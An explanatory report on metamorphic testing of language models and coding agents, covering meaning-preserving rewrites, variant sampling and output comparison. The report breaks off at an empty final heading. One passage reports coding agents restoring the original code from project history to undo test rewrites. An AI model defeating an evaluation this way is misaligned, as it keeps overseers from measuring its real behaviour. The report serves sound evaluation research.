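# Metamorphic testing of language models: checking whether answers survive rewording that keeps the meaning

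## What metamorphic testing is and why it is used on language models

Metamorphic testing checks software by running it on two or more related inputs and comparing the outputs. The tester does not need to know the right output for any input, only how the outputs should relate to each other. Three computer scientists described the method in 1998 for programs such as search routines and equation solvers, and researchers have applied it to language-processing software since about 2018. To test a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives), researchers usually reword a question, program or requirement without changing its meaning and check whether the answer stays the same.

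### The oracle problem and a way round it

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, such as a label that a person gave the input, a test suite that code must pass, or a proof checker. Testing methods tend to rely on an oracle, but often none is available. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, define the oracle problem as having no oracle, or having one that takes too many resources to use. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the technical report that introduced the method, gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can easily check that the output is a path between the two points, but checking that no shorter path exists means solving the whole problem again by another method.

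Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes sin(x), but has no trusted value of sin(1.234) to compare with its output. Because sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x, the program should return the same number, up to rounding, for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. If the program mistakenly adds up only the first three terms of the power series for sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, it returns 0.9447 for 1.234, which looks plausible, but 0.9612 for 1.9076. The mismatch shows the tester that the program is faulty, even without knowing that the true value is 0.9438.

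The mismatch does not show which of the two outputs is wrong (here both are). Agreement would have shown even less, since a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies the identity. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore treat such an identity as a necessary condition, which a correct program must meet but an incorrect one may also meet.

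### The metamorphic relation

The general name for a rule like the sine identity is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, R_i is the input relation and R_o is the output relation. Whenever the inputs satisfy R_i, the outputs must satisfy R_o. For the sine program, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). A violation is a case where R_i holds but R_o does not.

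If the input relation R_i does not hold, the implication requires nothing of the outputs, so a difference between them is not evidence of a fault. This hardly matters for the sine program, where subtraction guarantees R_i, but it matters a lot for language, where rewording can accidentally change the meaning.

To test the sine program, the tester picks a source input, such as 1.234, and applies the transformation, subtracting it from π to get the follow-up input. The tester then runs the program on both inputs and checks whether the two outputs satisfy R_o. The same steps work for any source input, so a computer can repeat them on as many inputs as it generates.

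Zheng and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, a relation over all the inputs and outputs together, which lets the tester build a follow-up input from the source output. The 1998 report already contains such relations. If the program returns a shortest path from x to y that passes through a point v, the tester can run it again to find the distances from x to v and from v to y, which must add up to the original distance. Cho and colleagues found that the narrower implication covered almost every relation they collected for language tasks.

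### The same steps on a language model

Natural language inference is a standard exercise in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). In a study of 561,267 tests, Cho and colleagues found the following failure in OpenAI's GPT-4.

The source input had the premise "A man is playing the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis "A man is playing at a concert". The transformation was paraphrasing, which produced a follow-up input with the premise "The man plays the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis "At a concert, a man is performing". Both runs used the same instruction, which asked for a one-word verdict, so only the text under judgement differed. The input relation is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and the output relation is again f(x₁)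 = f(x₂). GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the source input and "entailment" to the paraphrase, which violates the relation.

Cho and colleagues note in a footnote that "neutral" is the right verdict, since the man could be playing at home. The paraphrase is imperfect because it changes "playing" to "performing", but the new wording doesn't make it any more certain that a flautist at a microphone is at a concert, so the second verdict is wrong. The comparison alone showed only that at least one verdict was wrong, provided the paraphrase was fair. A single pair also can't show that the rewording caused the change, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

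### Testing without labels and testing with an oracle

The flute example needed no labels: the test compared two outputs with each other and stopped there. A second form of the test brings the oracle back. The tester grades the answer to the source input, grades the answer to the follow-up input, and asks whether correctness survived the transformation. The two forms can disagree about the same pair of answers. For a question with exactly one right answer, the possibilities are these:

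| Answer to the source input | Answer to the follow-up input | Without labels | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no violation | correctness survives |
| right | wrong | violation | correctness lost |
| wrong | right | violation | correctness gained |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | no violation | wrong both times |
| wrong | wrong in another way | violation | wrong both times |

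Label-free testing misses the errors in the fourth row, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings passes. An oracle is worth having for the second and third rows, because without one a tester can't tell whether the rewording made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct.

Grading also helps where a task has many right answers. Two programs that sort a list may share hardly a line of text, and deciding whether they do the same thing is hard, whereas running each against a test suite is routine. But grading needs an oracle, which metamorphic testing was meant to do without, and Cho and colleagues note that testers do not typically use the method when they have labelled data. Testers who use it anyway can already find out whether the model gets an item right, and want to know whether the model would still get it right if it were reworded.

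Chen and colleagues gave a small example of this in 1998, using a program that solves systems of linear equations by Gaussian elimination, which cancels one unknown at a time. The program had a mistake in how it chose the coefficient to work with at each step. Given three equations, it returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), so an ordinary oracle that substituted those values back into the equations would have passed it. They then swapped the second and third equations, which doesn't change the solution, and the program reported that there was no solution.

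### Relations that require the output to change

Under some metamorphic relations, the output should change. Replacing a word with its antonym, for example, should often change the answer, and a model that gives the same answer in those cases has failed to capture the sentence's meaning. In relation extraction, where a system identifies how two entities in a text are connected, swapping the entities in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the answer. Cho and colleagues gathered 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from earlier papers and found that equivalence was the most common output relation, followed by difference.

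The output should also sometimes stay the same even when the input's meaning changes. For example, replacing Cuba with Canada in a complaint about an airline changes what the complaint is about but should not change its tone. The rest of this report covers the stricter case, in which the rewritten input means the same as the original, so the answer must stay equivalent or stay correct.

### From 1998 to the 2026 survey

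Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing partly to address the oracle problem and partly to make better use of tests that pass. They observed that testers learn from tests that reveal an error but usually do nothing more with the ones that pass. They proposed assuming that the program still had errors despite its apparently correct output, and deriving the next test from the passing one to target mistakes common in such programs. They singled out testing without an oracle as a particularly interesting use of the technique.

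Metamorphic testing took about twenty years to reach language software, according to a literature search by Cho and colleagues. They reviewed 1,024 papers indexed between January 1998 and June 2024 and kept the 44 that tested a language system and specified their metamorphic relations. None of the 44 appeared before 2018, three appeared that year, and 14 appeared in 2023. The search excluded papers that tested only for fairness or bias, so it may have missed some early work.

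*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea to more language researchers through a tool called CheckList. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues say that two of its three types of test derive from metamorphic testing. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as adding a typo or replacing a place name. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Neither type needs labels, and the sentiment tests used unlabelled tweets about airlines. Swapping place names in these tweets changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases.

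The first framework made for large language models in particular seems to have been METAL. Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, wrote five templates from which a program can generate relations by the hundred. The simplest is

M(input, prompt) = M(P(input), prompt)

where M is the model, the prompt is the instruction that sets the task, and P is a perturbation of the text such as swapping characters or substituting synonyms. A companion template puts ≠ in place of = for perturbations that alter the meaning. With 13 kinds of perturbation they examined Google's PaLM, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on six tasks, looking at robustness, fairness, variation between repeated runs, and response time. They left correctness out on purpose, on the ground that it is already the primary measure of what such models can do. METAL is therefore label-free testing in its pure form, with the blind spot that goes with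 it.

Zheng and colleagues searched the literature through April 2026 and found 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Seventy of them test language models or systems built on them. Thirty-four use language models for part of the testing, such as proposing relations or writing transformations, so 11 must do both. Zheng and colleagues date the acceleration of this research to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. T. Y. Chen, first author of the 1998 report, is also an author of the survey.

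### Why testers want it for language models

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives practical reasons for using metamorphic testing. Failures of language models can be rare and can depend on phrasing, so a tester who wants real confidence may need millions of inputs, more than anyone can pay people to label. Building on ready-made models makes the shortage of labels worse. Companies once had to collect labelled examples to train a sentiment classifier and could test with some of them, but a company that writes a prompt for an existing model has none. For open-ended tasks, the labellers may also disagree on what a correct answer looks like. A metamorphic relation only has to be defined once, and it then serves as the oracle for any number of generated pairs.

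Terragni writes as an advocate of the method, and his doctoral supervisor, Cheung, co-wrote the 1998 report. He concedes that the open-endedness that makes labels scarce also makes it harder to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Still, the argument from cost seems sound for anyone who has plenty of text and no labels.

Metamorphic testing is also useful to people who do have labels. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Each question appears in only one wording, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles other wordings. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. The models had nearly the same accuracy, at 91.1% and 91.3%, but swapping two adjacent letters in a question changed BERT's answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0%.

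## Changing the input without changing its meaning

A changed answer is evidence of a fault only if the rewriting kept the meaning. Testers have many ways to rewrite prose and code, and some keep the meaning much more reliably than others.

### Rewriting prose

The smallest change is a typing error. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) changed the chat message "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried" and expected a model to still classify it as negative. Readers can correct this error because "I'm so tried" makes no sense. But swapping the same letters in "the suspect was tried on Monday" gives "the suspect was tired on Monday", which makes sense but means something different.

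Synonym replacement swaps a word for one that means much the same. Whether the swap keeps the meaning depends partly on the model's task. Racharak and colleagues changed "I'm so tired" to "I'm so exhausted", and Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". In both pairs the new word is stronger. This doesn't matter if the model only has to choose between positive, neutral and negative, but a model that awards one to five stars should probably rate the excellent movie higher.

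A paraphrase recasts the whole sentence. Racharak and colleagues turned "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into "Is a penguin in Miami commonly found?". Back-translation produces paraphrases automatically by translating the sentence into another language and back. Translated into French and back, the penguin question might become "Would it be usual to come across a penguin in Miami?". The tester doesn't control what changes, and each translation can lose information. Finnish, for instance, has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a story about a woman may come back from Finnish as a story about a man.

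The last common method adds an irrelevant sentence without changing the original words, as in "My sister sent me a postcard last week. Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?". The tester has to be sure that the addition is irrelevant. One test in *Test It Before You Trust It* adds a single word, producing "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami quickly?". The model is supposed to ignore the word or make sense of it from the context. The answer is still no, but the question is now about speed, so a model that handled it differently would not have misread it.

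### Rewriting code

Code is easier to rewrite safely, because a programming language has exact rules about what each construct does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) found 94 transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables was by far the most popular, appearing in 25 of the 28. The table gives Python examples of the main kinds and a way each can go wrong.

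| Rewrite | Before | After | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total = price * n` | `amount = price * n` | the function already has a variable called `amount` |
| Reordering operands | `a + b` | `b + a` | `a` and `b` are pieces of text, which `+` joins in order |
| Swapping branches and negating the condition | `x if n > 0 else y` | `y if not (n > 0) else x` | the tool negates only part of a longer condition |
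| Rewriting a loop | a `for` loop | a `while` loop | the tool mishandles an early exit from the loop |
| Adding dead code | `return rate` | `if False: rate = 0` and then `return rate` | `rate` is defined outside the function |
| Adding redundant parentheses | `a + b * c` | `a + (b * c)` | the parentheses go round `a + b` instead |

In the dead-code example, inserting `rate = 0` makes the function crash even though the line never runs. Python treats any name assigned in a function as local to it, even if the assignment is unreachable, so `rate` no longer refers to the variable defined outside the function. Using a new name instead of `rate` would make the insertion safe.

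Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, built a catalogue of 14 rewrites for Python. They wanted to test coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code until it has fixed a reported fault. Their loop rewrite turns

```
for item in basket:
    pay(item)
```

into

```
it = iter(basket)
while True:
    try:
        item = next(it)
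    except StopIteration:
        break
    pay(item)
```

This example is slightly simplified. Both versions pay for each item in turn and stop when the basket is empty. The second writes out the steps that Python performs automatically in the first.

Some of the 14 changes imitate tidying that a developer might do, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others are meant to make the agent's task harder. One splits a piece of text such as "timeout" into "time" + "out", so that a search for the whole word no longer finds it. Two add an unused variable or method containing a word from the fault report, as a decoy that turns up when the agent searches for that word.

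### Who does the rewriting

The simplest rewriter is a fixed rule that works on the raw text, such as "swap two adjacent letters" or "replace every `i` with `j`". Rules like this are fast and give the same result every time, but they ignore what the characters mean. For example, replacing every `i` in a program to rename a variable also turns `if` into `jf`.

A syntax-tree rewriter first parses the program, so it can distinguish a variable named `i` from the letter `i` in a keyword. Mahmud and colleagues used such a tool and found that the hard part was still deciding where each rewrite is safe. Python programs don't usually declare types, so the rewriter has to work out whether `a + b` adds numbers or joins text. A program may have redefined a built-in function such as `next`, which would break the loop rewrite above. It may also inspect its own variables as it runs, in which case even an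 unused variable can change its behaviour. Their rewriter therefore skipped any place where it couldn't establish that the change was safe. For example, its renaming rule doesn't rename functions, parameters, loop variables or anything assigned more than once.

Some published transformations change the meaning they are supposed to preserve. Hort and colleagues tested 39 transformations that four of the publications had released as working code and described as preserving meaning. They ran the transformations on C and C++ functions and read up to 20 of the results for each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did in at least one result, though this figure doesn't show how many functions they broke.

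The third option is to ask another language model to do the rewriting. For prose, this is often the only practical way to get a fluent paraphrase, but the model can change the meaning, as in the previous section's flute example, where "playing" became "performing". In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often this happens with code. They asked six models to make Python programs faster or simpler, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing. They discarded rewrites that timed out or failed to compile, which left 3,538. The share of each model's rewrites that gave a different output from the original on at least one input ranged from 19%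 for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral.

A current model asked for light rewrites would probably do better than these six, because none of them is among the strongest models of 2026, and making a program faster requires deeper changes than renaming a variable. But a test that reports failures in a few per cent of cases needs a rewriter that is wrong far less often than this.

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, combined the second and third options. Their system uses a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to invent rewrites and write programs that carry them out. Once such a program exists, it applies the same rewrite to any number of inputs without calling the model again. To invent a rewrite, the model gets five example programs and a list of the rewrites it has already proposed, with an instruction to come up with something different. It then writes 20 candidate implementations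 of each idea, and the system keeps the one with the highest score on a set of n test programs:

R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ))

Here T is the candidate, xᵢ is a test program and T(xᵢ) is its rewritten version. A is 1 if the rewritten version still passes its unit tests and 0 if it doesn't. L, between 0 and 1, measures how different the two versions are according to the model under test. In this work, that model was a clone detector, which judges whether two programs do the same thing. Because A multiplies L, a candidate scores zero on any program it breaks.

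Hooda and colleagues tested rewrites on 1,000 programs, counting a success when a rewrite changed the program and the program still passed its tests. Their automatically written renamer succeeded on 760 programs, compared with 989 for a hand-written one from earlier work, but their loop converter succeeded on 706, compared with 621 for the hand-written version. These counts aren't error rates, because a low count can mean either that a rewrite often breaks programs or that it rarely applies. The 20 new rewrites had between 11 and 840 successes. Some, such as "Exponential Base Conversion with Dynamic Radix Chaining", seem unlikely to resemble code a person would write.

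### Choosing which variants to test

A tester with 14 rewrite rules and a large program can make far more variants than anyone could run. Applying one rule at a time shows which kinds of rewrite, such as renaming, change the model's answer. But real programs differ in many ways at once, and a model may handle each rewrite separately but fail when several are combined.

Random sampling covers the combinations. The sampler in *A Jagged Frontier* starts from a repository (all the files of a software project), a report of a fault in it, and a reference fix written by the project's developers. It makes 20 variants of the repository, building each one from a fresh copy as follows:

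1. It draws three of the 14 rewrites at random, which allows 364 combinations.
2. For each of the three, it draws a number p between 0 and 1, and includes each source file with probability p. It always includes the files that the reference fix edits, and never touches the test files.
3. In each included file, it finds every place where the rewrite is applicable and safe, and rewrites a random 70% of them.

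Drawing a new p for each rewrite varies how much of the project changes. One rewrite may reach hardly any files beyond those in the reference fix, while another covers nearly the whole project. If p were always one half, every variant of a large repository would have changes in about half its files. The rewrites always include the files in the reference fix, so the agent will encounter rewritten code where it has to work. They leave the test files unchanged, so the same tests measure success before and after. On average, the rewrites target about 7% of a project's lines.

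For the two decoy rewrites, a language model first picks out method names and pieces of text from the fault report for the decoys to use. Mahmud and colleagues limited each decoy rewrite to five of these keywords and ten files, not counting the files in the reference fix. Without the limits, agents often noticed that something was wrong with the code and restored the original version from the project's history, which defeats the purpose of the test. Even with the limits, at least one agent found the rewrites in the latest entry of the project's history and undid them.

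Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because the sampler chooses variants without using the agent's responses. Let p₀ be the agent's chance of fixing the original, and let p(V) be its chance of fixing variant V. Random sampling estimates the average damage, which is p₀ minus the mean of p(V). The damage from the worst variant is p₀ minus the minimum of p(V), which can't be smaller than the average. Suppose an agent always fixes the original, always fixes 18 of the 20 variants and never fixes the other two. The average damage is 10 percentage points, but someone who searched for a harmful variant could make the agent fail every time. Mahmud and colleagues found small average losses in most of their experiments, but the losses on particular variants could still be very large.

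The bound concerns the worst these rewrites could do. An agent could have less trouble than this with ordinary code, because ordinary projects don't contain decoy methods or conditions wrapped in double negatives. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to decide which agents to deploy. That seems reasonable for comparing agents, but less so for predicting how often an agent will fail in practice.

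A guided search uses the model's responses to choose which rewrites to keep. Hooda and colleagues start with one program, apply every available rewrite to it, discard the results that fail the unit tests, and keep the five that the clone detector rates as least like the original. They repeat this on the remaining programs for ten rounds. On a scale from 0 ("same program") to 1 ("different program"), this search with the 20 new rewrites raised the average rating from a detector called CodeBERT to 0.947, even though the original and final versions passed the same tests. With hand-written rewrites from earlier work, the average reached only 0.243. So the search depends heavily on having varied rewrites to choose from, and its results describe programs built specifically to fool the detector.

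### Searching for the word the model relies on

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, applied guided search to prose. They tested small models trained to sort film reviews, news items or software issue reports into categories. Their best method for choosing which word to change was occlusion, which hides each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. The model relies most on the word that causes the biggest drop when hidden. A second language model then removes that word or replaces it with a weaker word.

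One type of rewrite replaces one word. For example, "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" becomes "The acting was good, but the plot was weak", and "A boring and predictable movie" becomes "A plain and predictable movie". A second type inserts a distracting word, so that "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective".

These rewrites don't seem to keep the meaning. "Superb" implies "good", but not the reverse. A reader who called the fresh perspective positive could reasonably change their mind on learning that it was terrible. Chen and Besenk need only the correct category to stay the same. That can still make a valid metamorphic relation, but a weaker one than the strict relation, in which both inputs mean the same. Guiding the rewrites towards the word the model relies on most makes the problem worse, because a good classifier should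 rely most on the words that carry the most evidence, and changing those words will often change the meaning.

Chen and Besenk filtered out variants that seemed to change the meaning. A separate model estimated the probability that the original implies the rewrite, and the reverse. A variant passed if the smaller probability was above 0.08 and it read about as naturally as the original. This threshold is very low, since a variant could pass even when the model rated it very unlikely to match the original. They set it where the number of surviving failures began to fall steeply, and they acknowledge that choosing a threshold from the results could introduce bias.

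Even this lenient filter removed many variants. Simply deleting the most important word from film reviews changed the DistilBERT model's prediction in 17.57% of variants, but only 1.71% of variants both changed the prediction and passed the filter. Human judges thought the correct category still applied in 89.8% of the variants where a language model removed or weakened a word, and in 78.1% of those where it inserted one. The next section covers how many reported failures are false alarms caused by errors like these.

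Using occlusion to choose the word helped only a little. When a language model removed or weakened a word chosen by occlusion, 4.63% of variants produced a failure that passed the filter, compared with 3.91% when the word was chosen at random. For inserted words, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

The search did find some failures, though. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The agency's name has little to do with the topic, so this looks like a real fault. Deleting the word "bug" from a software issue also changed the prediction, even where the rest of the text clearly described an error. This is less clearly a fault. A model should recognise an error message without the label, but "bug" is the reporter's own description of the problem, and a person sorting the issues would use it too.

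### Checking that the meaning survived

The exact standard for programs is observational equivalence, which means nobody could tell the two programs apart by running them. Mahmud and colleagues require that, on every possible input, both programs return the same value or raise the same error and have the same visible effects, such as writing to a file. If one program stops, the other must too. The code can look different, and in practice people also ignore small differences in speed.

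No general method can decide whether any two programs give the same output for every possible input. This follows from a theorem that the logician H. G. Rice published in 1953. A tester can still argue that a specific rewrite is safe under certain conditions, such as changing `a + b` to `b + a` when both values are known to be whole numbers. For more complicated rewrites, testers usually run both programs and compare their outputs.

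Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 rewrites on three Python projects: SymPy, which does symbolic mathematics and has 12,994 tests; sqlfluff, which checks database queries and has 10,060; and xarray, which handles tables of data with many dimensions and has 19,917. They applied one rewrite at a time everywhere it could go in a project, ran all the tests and compared the results with those from the original code. Every test gave the same result under all 14 rewrites. The check was demanding in one way, since the sampler later changes only 70% of the possible places in a file.

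Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof. A test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. Suppose a rule turned `a + b` into `b + a` without checking types, in a function that the tests call only with numbers. Every test would pass, but a user who called the function with "ab" and "cd" would get "cdab" instead of "abcd".

Dristi and Dwyer found that this happens in practice. Their fuzzing exposed 933 rewrites that were not equivalent to the original, and 202 of those (about 22%) passed every test that came with the program. More tests didn't obviously help. In one collection, with about 21 tests per problem, the tests missed 22.4% of the faulty rewrites, while in another, with about eight per problem, they missed 20.7%. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests check the same paths through the code. Fuzzing can't prove that two programs are equivalent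 either, because a rewrite that matches the original on 2,000 inputs may differ on the next one.

Passing the large test suites of SymPy and the other two projects is better evidence that a rewrite kept the code's meaning than passing a handful of tests on a short exercise. But the suites cover only three projects, and Mahmud and colleagues did not rerun the tests on every variant they gave to the agents. If a rewrite broke something in another project, the failure would be wrongly counted against the agent.

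Several rewrites can be used together because observational equivalence is transitive. If a program P behaves like T₁(P) on every input, and T₁(P) behaves like T₂(T₁(P)) on every input, then P behaves like T₂(T₁(P)) on every input. By the same reasoning, a program's behavior stays the same after any number of rewrites in a row, as long as each one preserves it.

The argument is sound, but it depends on each rule being safe on any code it is applied to, including code that an earlier rule has already changed. The tests on the three projects only tried each rule on the original code. Also, if a rule went wrong in only one place in a thousand, a variant with 3,000 rewritten places would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Mahmud and colleagues say they made their rules so cautious because a single variant can change thousands of places.

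In prose, a series of rewordings can change the meaning even if each one nearly preserves it, because near-synonymy isn't transitive. "Warm" is close to "hot" and "hot" is close to "boiling", but "warm" is not close to "boiling". A tester who applies several synonym swaps or paraphrases in a row should therefore compare the final version with the original, not just with the previous version.

### Names that carry information

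The most popular code rewrite is renaming variables. This doesn't change what a program does, but it removes names that programmers chose to tell other people what the program is for. If a model does worse without those names, it may just have been using information that any human reader would use.

The objection is right about some tasks and wrong about others. Suppose a function called `add_vat` multiplies a price by 1.2. The code alone is enough to work out that it returns 60 for an input of 50, so a model that gets this right under one name and wrong under another has made a mistake. But if the question is what the function is for, the name is most of the evidence. If the function were renamed `f`, neither a person nor a model could tell from the multiplication that it adds a sales tax. Comments work the same way. Removing a note that all amounts are in pence has no effect on the program,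 but it can leave the reader unable to answer a question about the units.

So two observationally equivalent programs behave the same way, but one may be harder to understand than the other. *When Names Disappear* (2025) similarly distinguishes what a program does from its "naturalness". In one of the paper's experiments, models predict the result of running a program after its names have been changed. Renaming is a fair test for that task because the correct answer cannot depend on the names.

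The choice of new names also matters. A synonym, such as `amount` for `total`, keeps most of the information in the original name, a placeholder such as `v1` removes it, and a misleading name adds false information. For example, one of the rewrites in *When Names Disappear* uses the name `compute_max` for a function that sums numbers. All three kinds of renaming leave the code's behaviour unchanged, so a check for observational equivalence would pass them all.

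Misleading names seem to hurt performance more than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes earlier experiments with models of the CodeBERT family, in which shuffled or misleading names did more harm than random strings. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found a hint of the same effect when it tested whether models could recognise known algorithms in code. Random names lowered the share of algorithms that the models found by four to five percentage points, but a larger share of the algorithms they reported were really there. This is possibly because some of the original names were misleading, as when a method called "sort" doesn't contain the sorting algorithm in question.

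*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that misleading names can also give human programmers a false first impression, while descriptive ones help them. It treats confusing names and placeholders as stress tests, which show that a model is sensitive to names but not how often it would fail on real projects. For a fair comparison, people would need the same renamed code and enough time to read the code itself rather than rely on the names.

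The objection applies only partly to the sampler in *A Jagged Frontier*. Renaming is one of its 14 rewrites and leaves function names and parameters unchanged. The sampler uses a random five-letter name only if it can't find a suitable synonym. The decoys are more open to criticism, because an unused method named after something in the fault report is a false clue, and a human developer who searched the project for that name would find the method too.

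## Comparing the two outputs, and how many reported failures are real

A tester who runs the original prompt and a fair rewrite has two answers to compare. If both answers are one-word labels, a computer can compare them exactly. If they are sentences, the tester needs a way to judge whether they mean the same thing. Mistakes at this step lead to missed faults or false alarms, which are reported violations that the model didn't cause.

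### Labels, formulas and programs

In natural language inference, two answers agree if they give the same label. This comparison goes wrong only when the testing program misreads an answer. If a model writes "This is not a contradiction, so I'd say neutral", a program that takes the first label it finds will record "contradiction". Asking the model for a fixed format mostly prevents this. Numerical answers need a tolerance. The testing tool LLMORPH (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) treats two numbers as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other.

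Many outputs have more than one correct form. A model asked for a logical condition might write `!(a && b)` or `!a || !b`, where `!` means "not", `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". A truth table shows that the two are equivalent, because each is false only when `a` and `b` are both true. A condition with n variables has 2ⁿ cases, so 30 variables give more than a billion. For long conditions, testers use an automatic prover, which tries to show, without listing every case, that the two formulas always agree. A prover can run out of time, and a tester who counts undecided pairs as different will get false alarms. Whole theorem statements are harder to compare, and a later section covers them.

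The usual way to compare two programs is to run both on the same tests. This can miss real differences, as with the faulty rewrites in the previous section that passed every test. MRSQLGen, a system from Zheng and colleagues, runs the database queries that a model writes for two wordings of a request and compares the results. This can also miss differences, because a query for people over 18 and a query for people aged 18 or over return the same rows if nobody in the database is exactly 18. False alarms also occur, for example when two correct queries return the same rows in a different order. Terragni nevertheless expects fewer false alarms with code than with prose, because code either passes its tests or doesn't.

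### Sentences

The usual way to compare sentences automatically is to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model produces. Training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar lists. The tester treats the lists as vectors u and v and measures the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Depending on the relation, LLMORPH uses a threshold of 0.8 to count two answers as equivalent or a threshold of 0.4 to count them as different. Cho and colleagues started from a single threshold of 0.6, read a preliminary set of output pairs, and picked the values that kept 75% of the real faults in that set, accepting the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms.

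Embedding similarity is sometimes too low for answers that agree and too high for answers that disagree. "Unknown" and "The passage doesn't say" mean the same but share no words, so their similarity may be low. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1933" disagree but differ by only one digit. Zheng and colleagues report that the tool MeTMaP found many errors of the second kind in systems that look up text by its embedding, which often ranked a sentence with a similar structure above one with the right meaning. Terragni acknowledges that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle, so a test that needs no labels still depends on another model being right.

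A stricter method uses a natural language inference model to check whether each answer implies the other. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this test, which should distinguish 1932 from 1933. It can be too strict, though. "Paris, the capital of France" implies "Paris", but a model that interprets the answers literally may reject the reverse.

The most flexible method is to ask a language model, called a judge, whether the two answers agree. The judge can also read the question, so it can tell whether a difference in wording matters. But *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) cites studies in which judges gave conflicting verdicts on repeated calls, were sensitive to changes in their instructions, or graded too leniently.

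Ludwick and Hsiao use metamorphic testing on the judges themselves. In one test, a judge scores the toxicity of a dull paragraph about a neighbourhood energy programme, then scores it again with an added sentence that compares a residents' association to a daycare room. The second score should be at least as high as the first, with a small allowance for noise. They found faults in judges of all five qualities they examined, including fluency and faithfulness to a source text. Language models also decided which tests were valid. These judges scored single texts. To check a judge that compares two answers, a tester could similarly swap the answers and expect the same verdict.

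### Renaming the output back

Renaming can make two equivalent answers look different. If a tester renames the signals in a circuit description, so that `valid && ready` becomes `id_000 && id_001`, a model that understands the new description perfectly will use the new names in its answer. The two answers will then differ whether they are compared as text or by truth table, because `valid` and `id_000` are different variables.

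When a test renames parts of the input, the tester keeps a list of the old and new names and puts the old names back into the model's answer before comparing. This is called inverse mapping. If π is the renaming, x is the source input and f is the model, the test compares f(x) with π⁻¹(f(π(x))). *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) uses this method for hardware assertions, which are machine-checkable statements about how a circuit's signals must behave. The purpose is to separate a model's sensitivity to names from changes in how it relates the signals to each other.

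For example, if the model answers `id_001 && id_000`, inverse mapping turns this into `ready && valid`, which a truth table shows is equivalent to `valid && ready`. If the model answers `id_000 || id_001`, the result is `valid || ready`, which is a real difference.

Inverse mapping works only if each new name stands for exactly one old name. It must also replace whole names, because replacing `id_1` wherever those characters appear would change part of `id_10` too. A model may invent a name in its answer, and that name could clash with one of the originals.

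Prose has a similar problem. Some relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue require two outputs to be equal except for a word the tester substituted. Suppose the tester changes "Anna arrived" to "Paul arrived" and asks for French translations. The correct answers are "Anna est arrivée" and "Paul est arrivé". Putting Anna's name back into the second gives "Anna est arrivé", which lacks the final "e" of the first, so an exact comparison would wrongly report a failure.

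### A study of 561,267 tests

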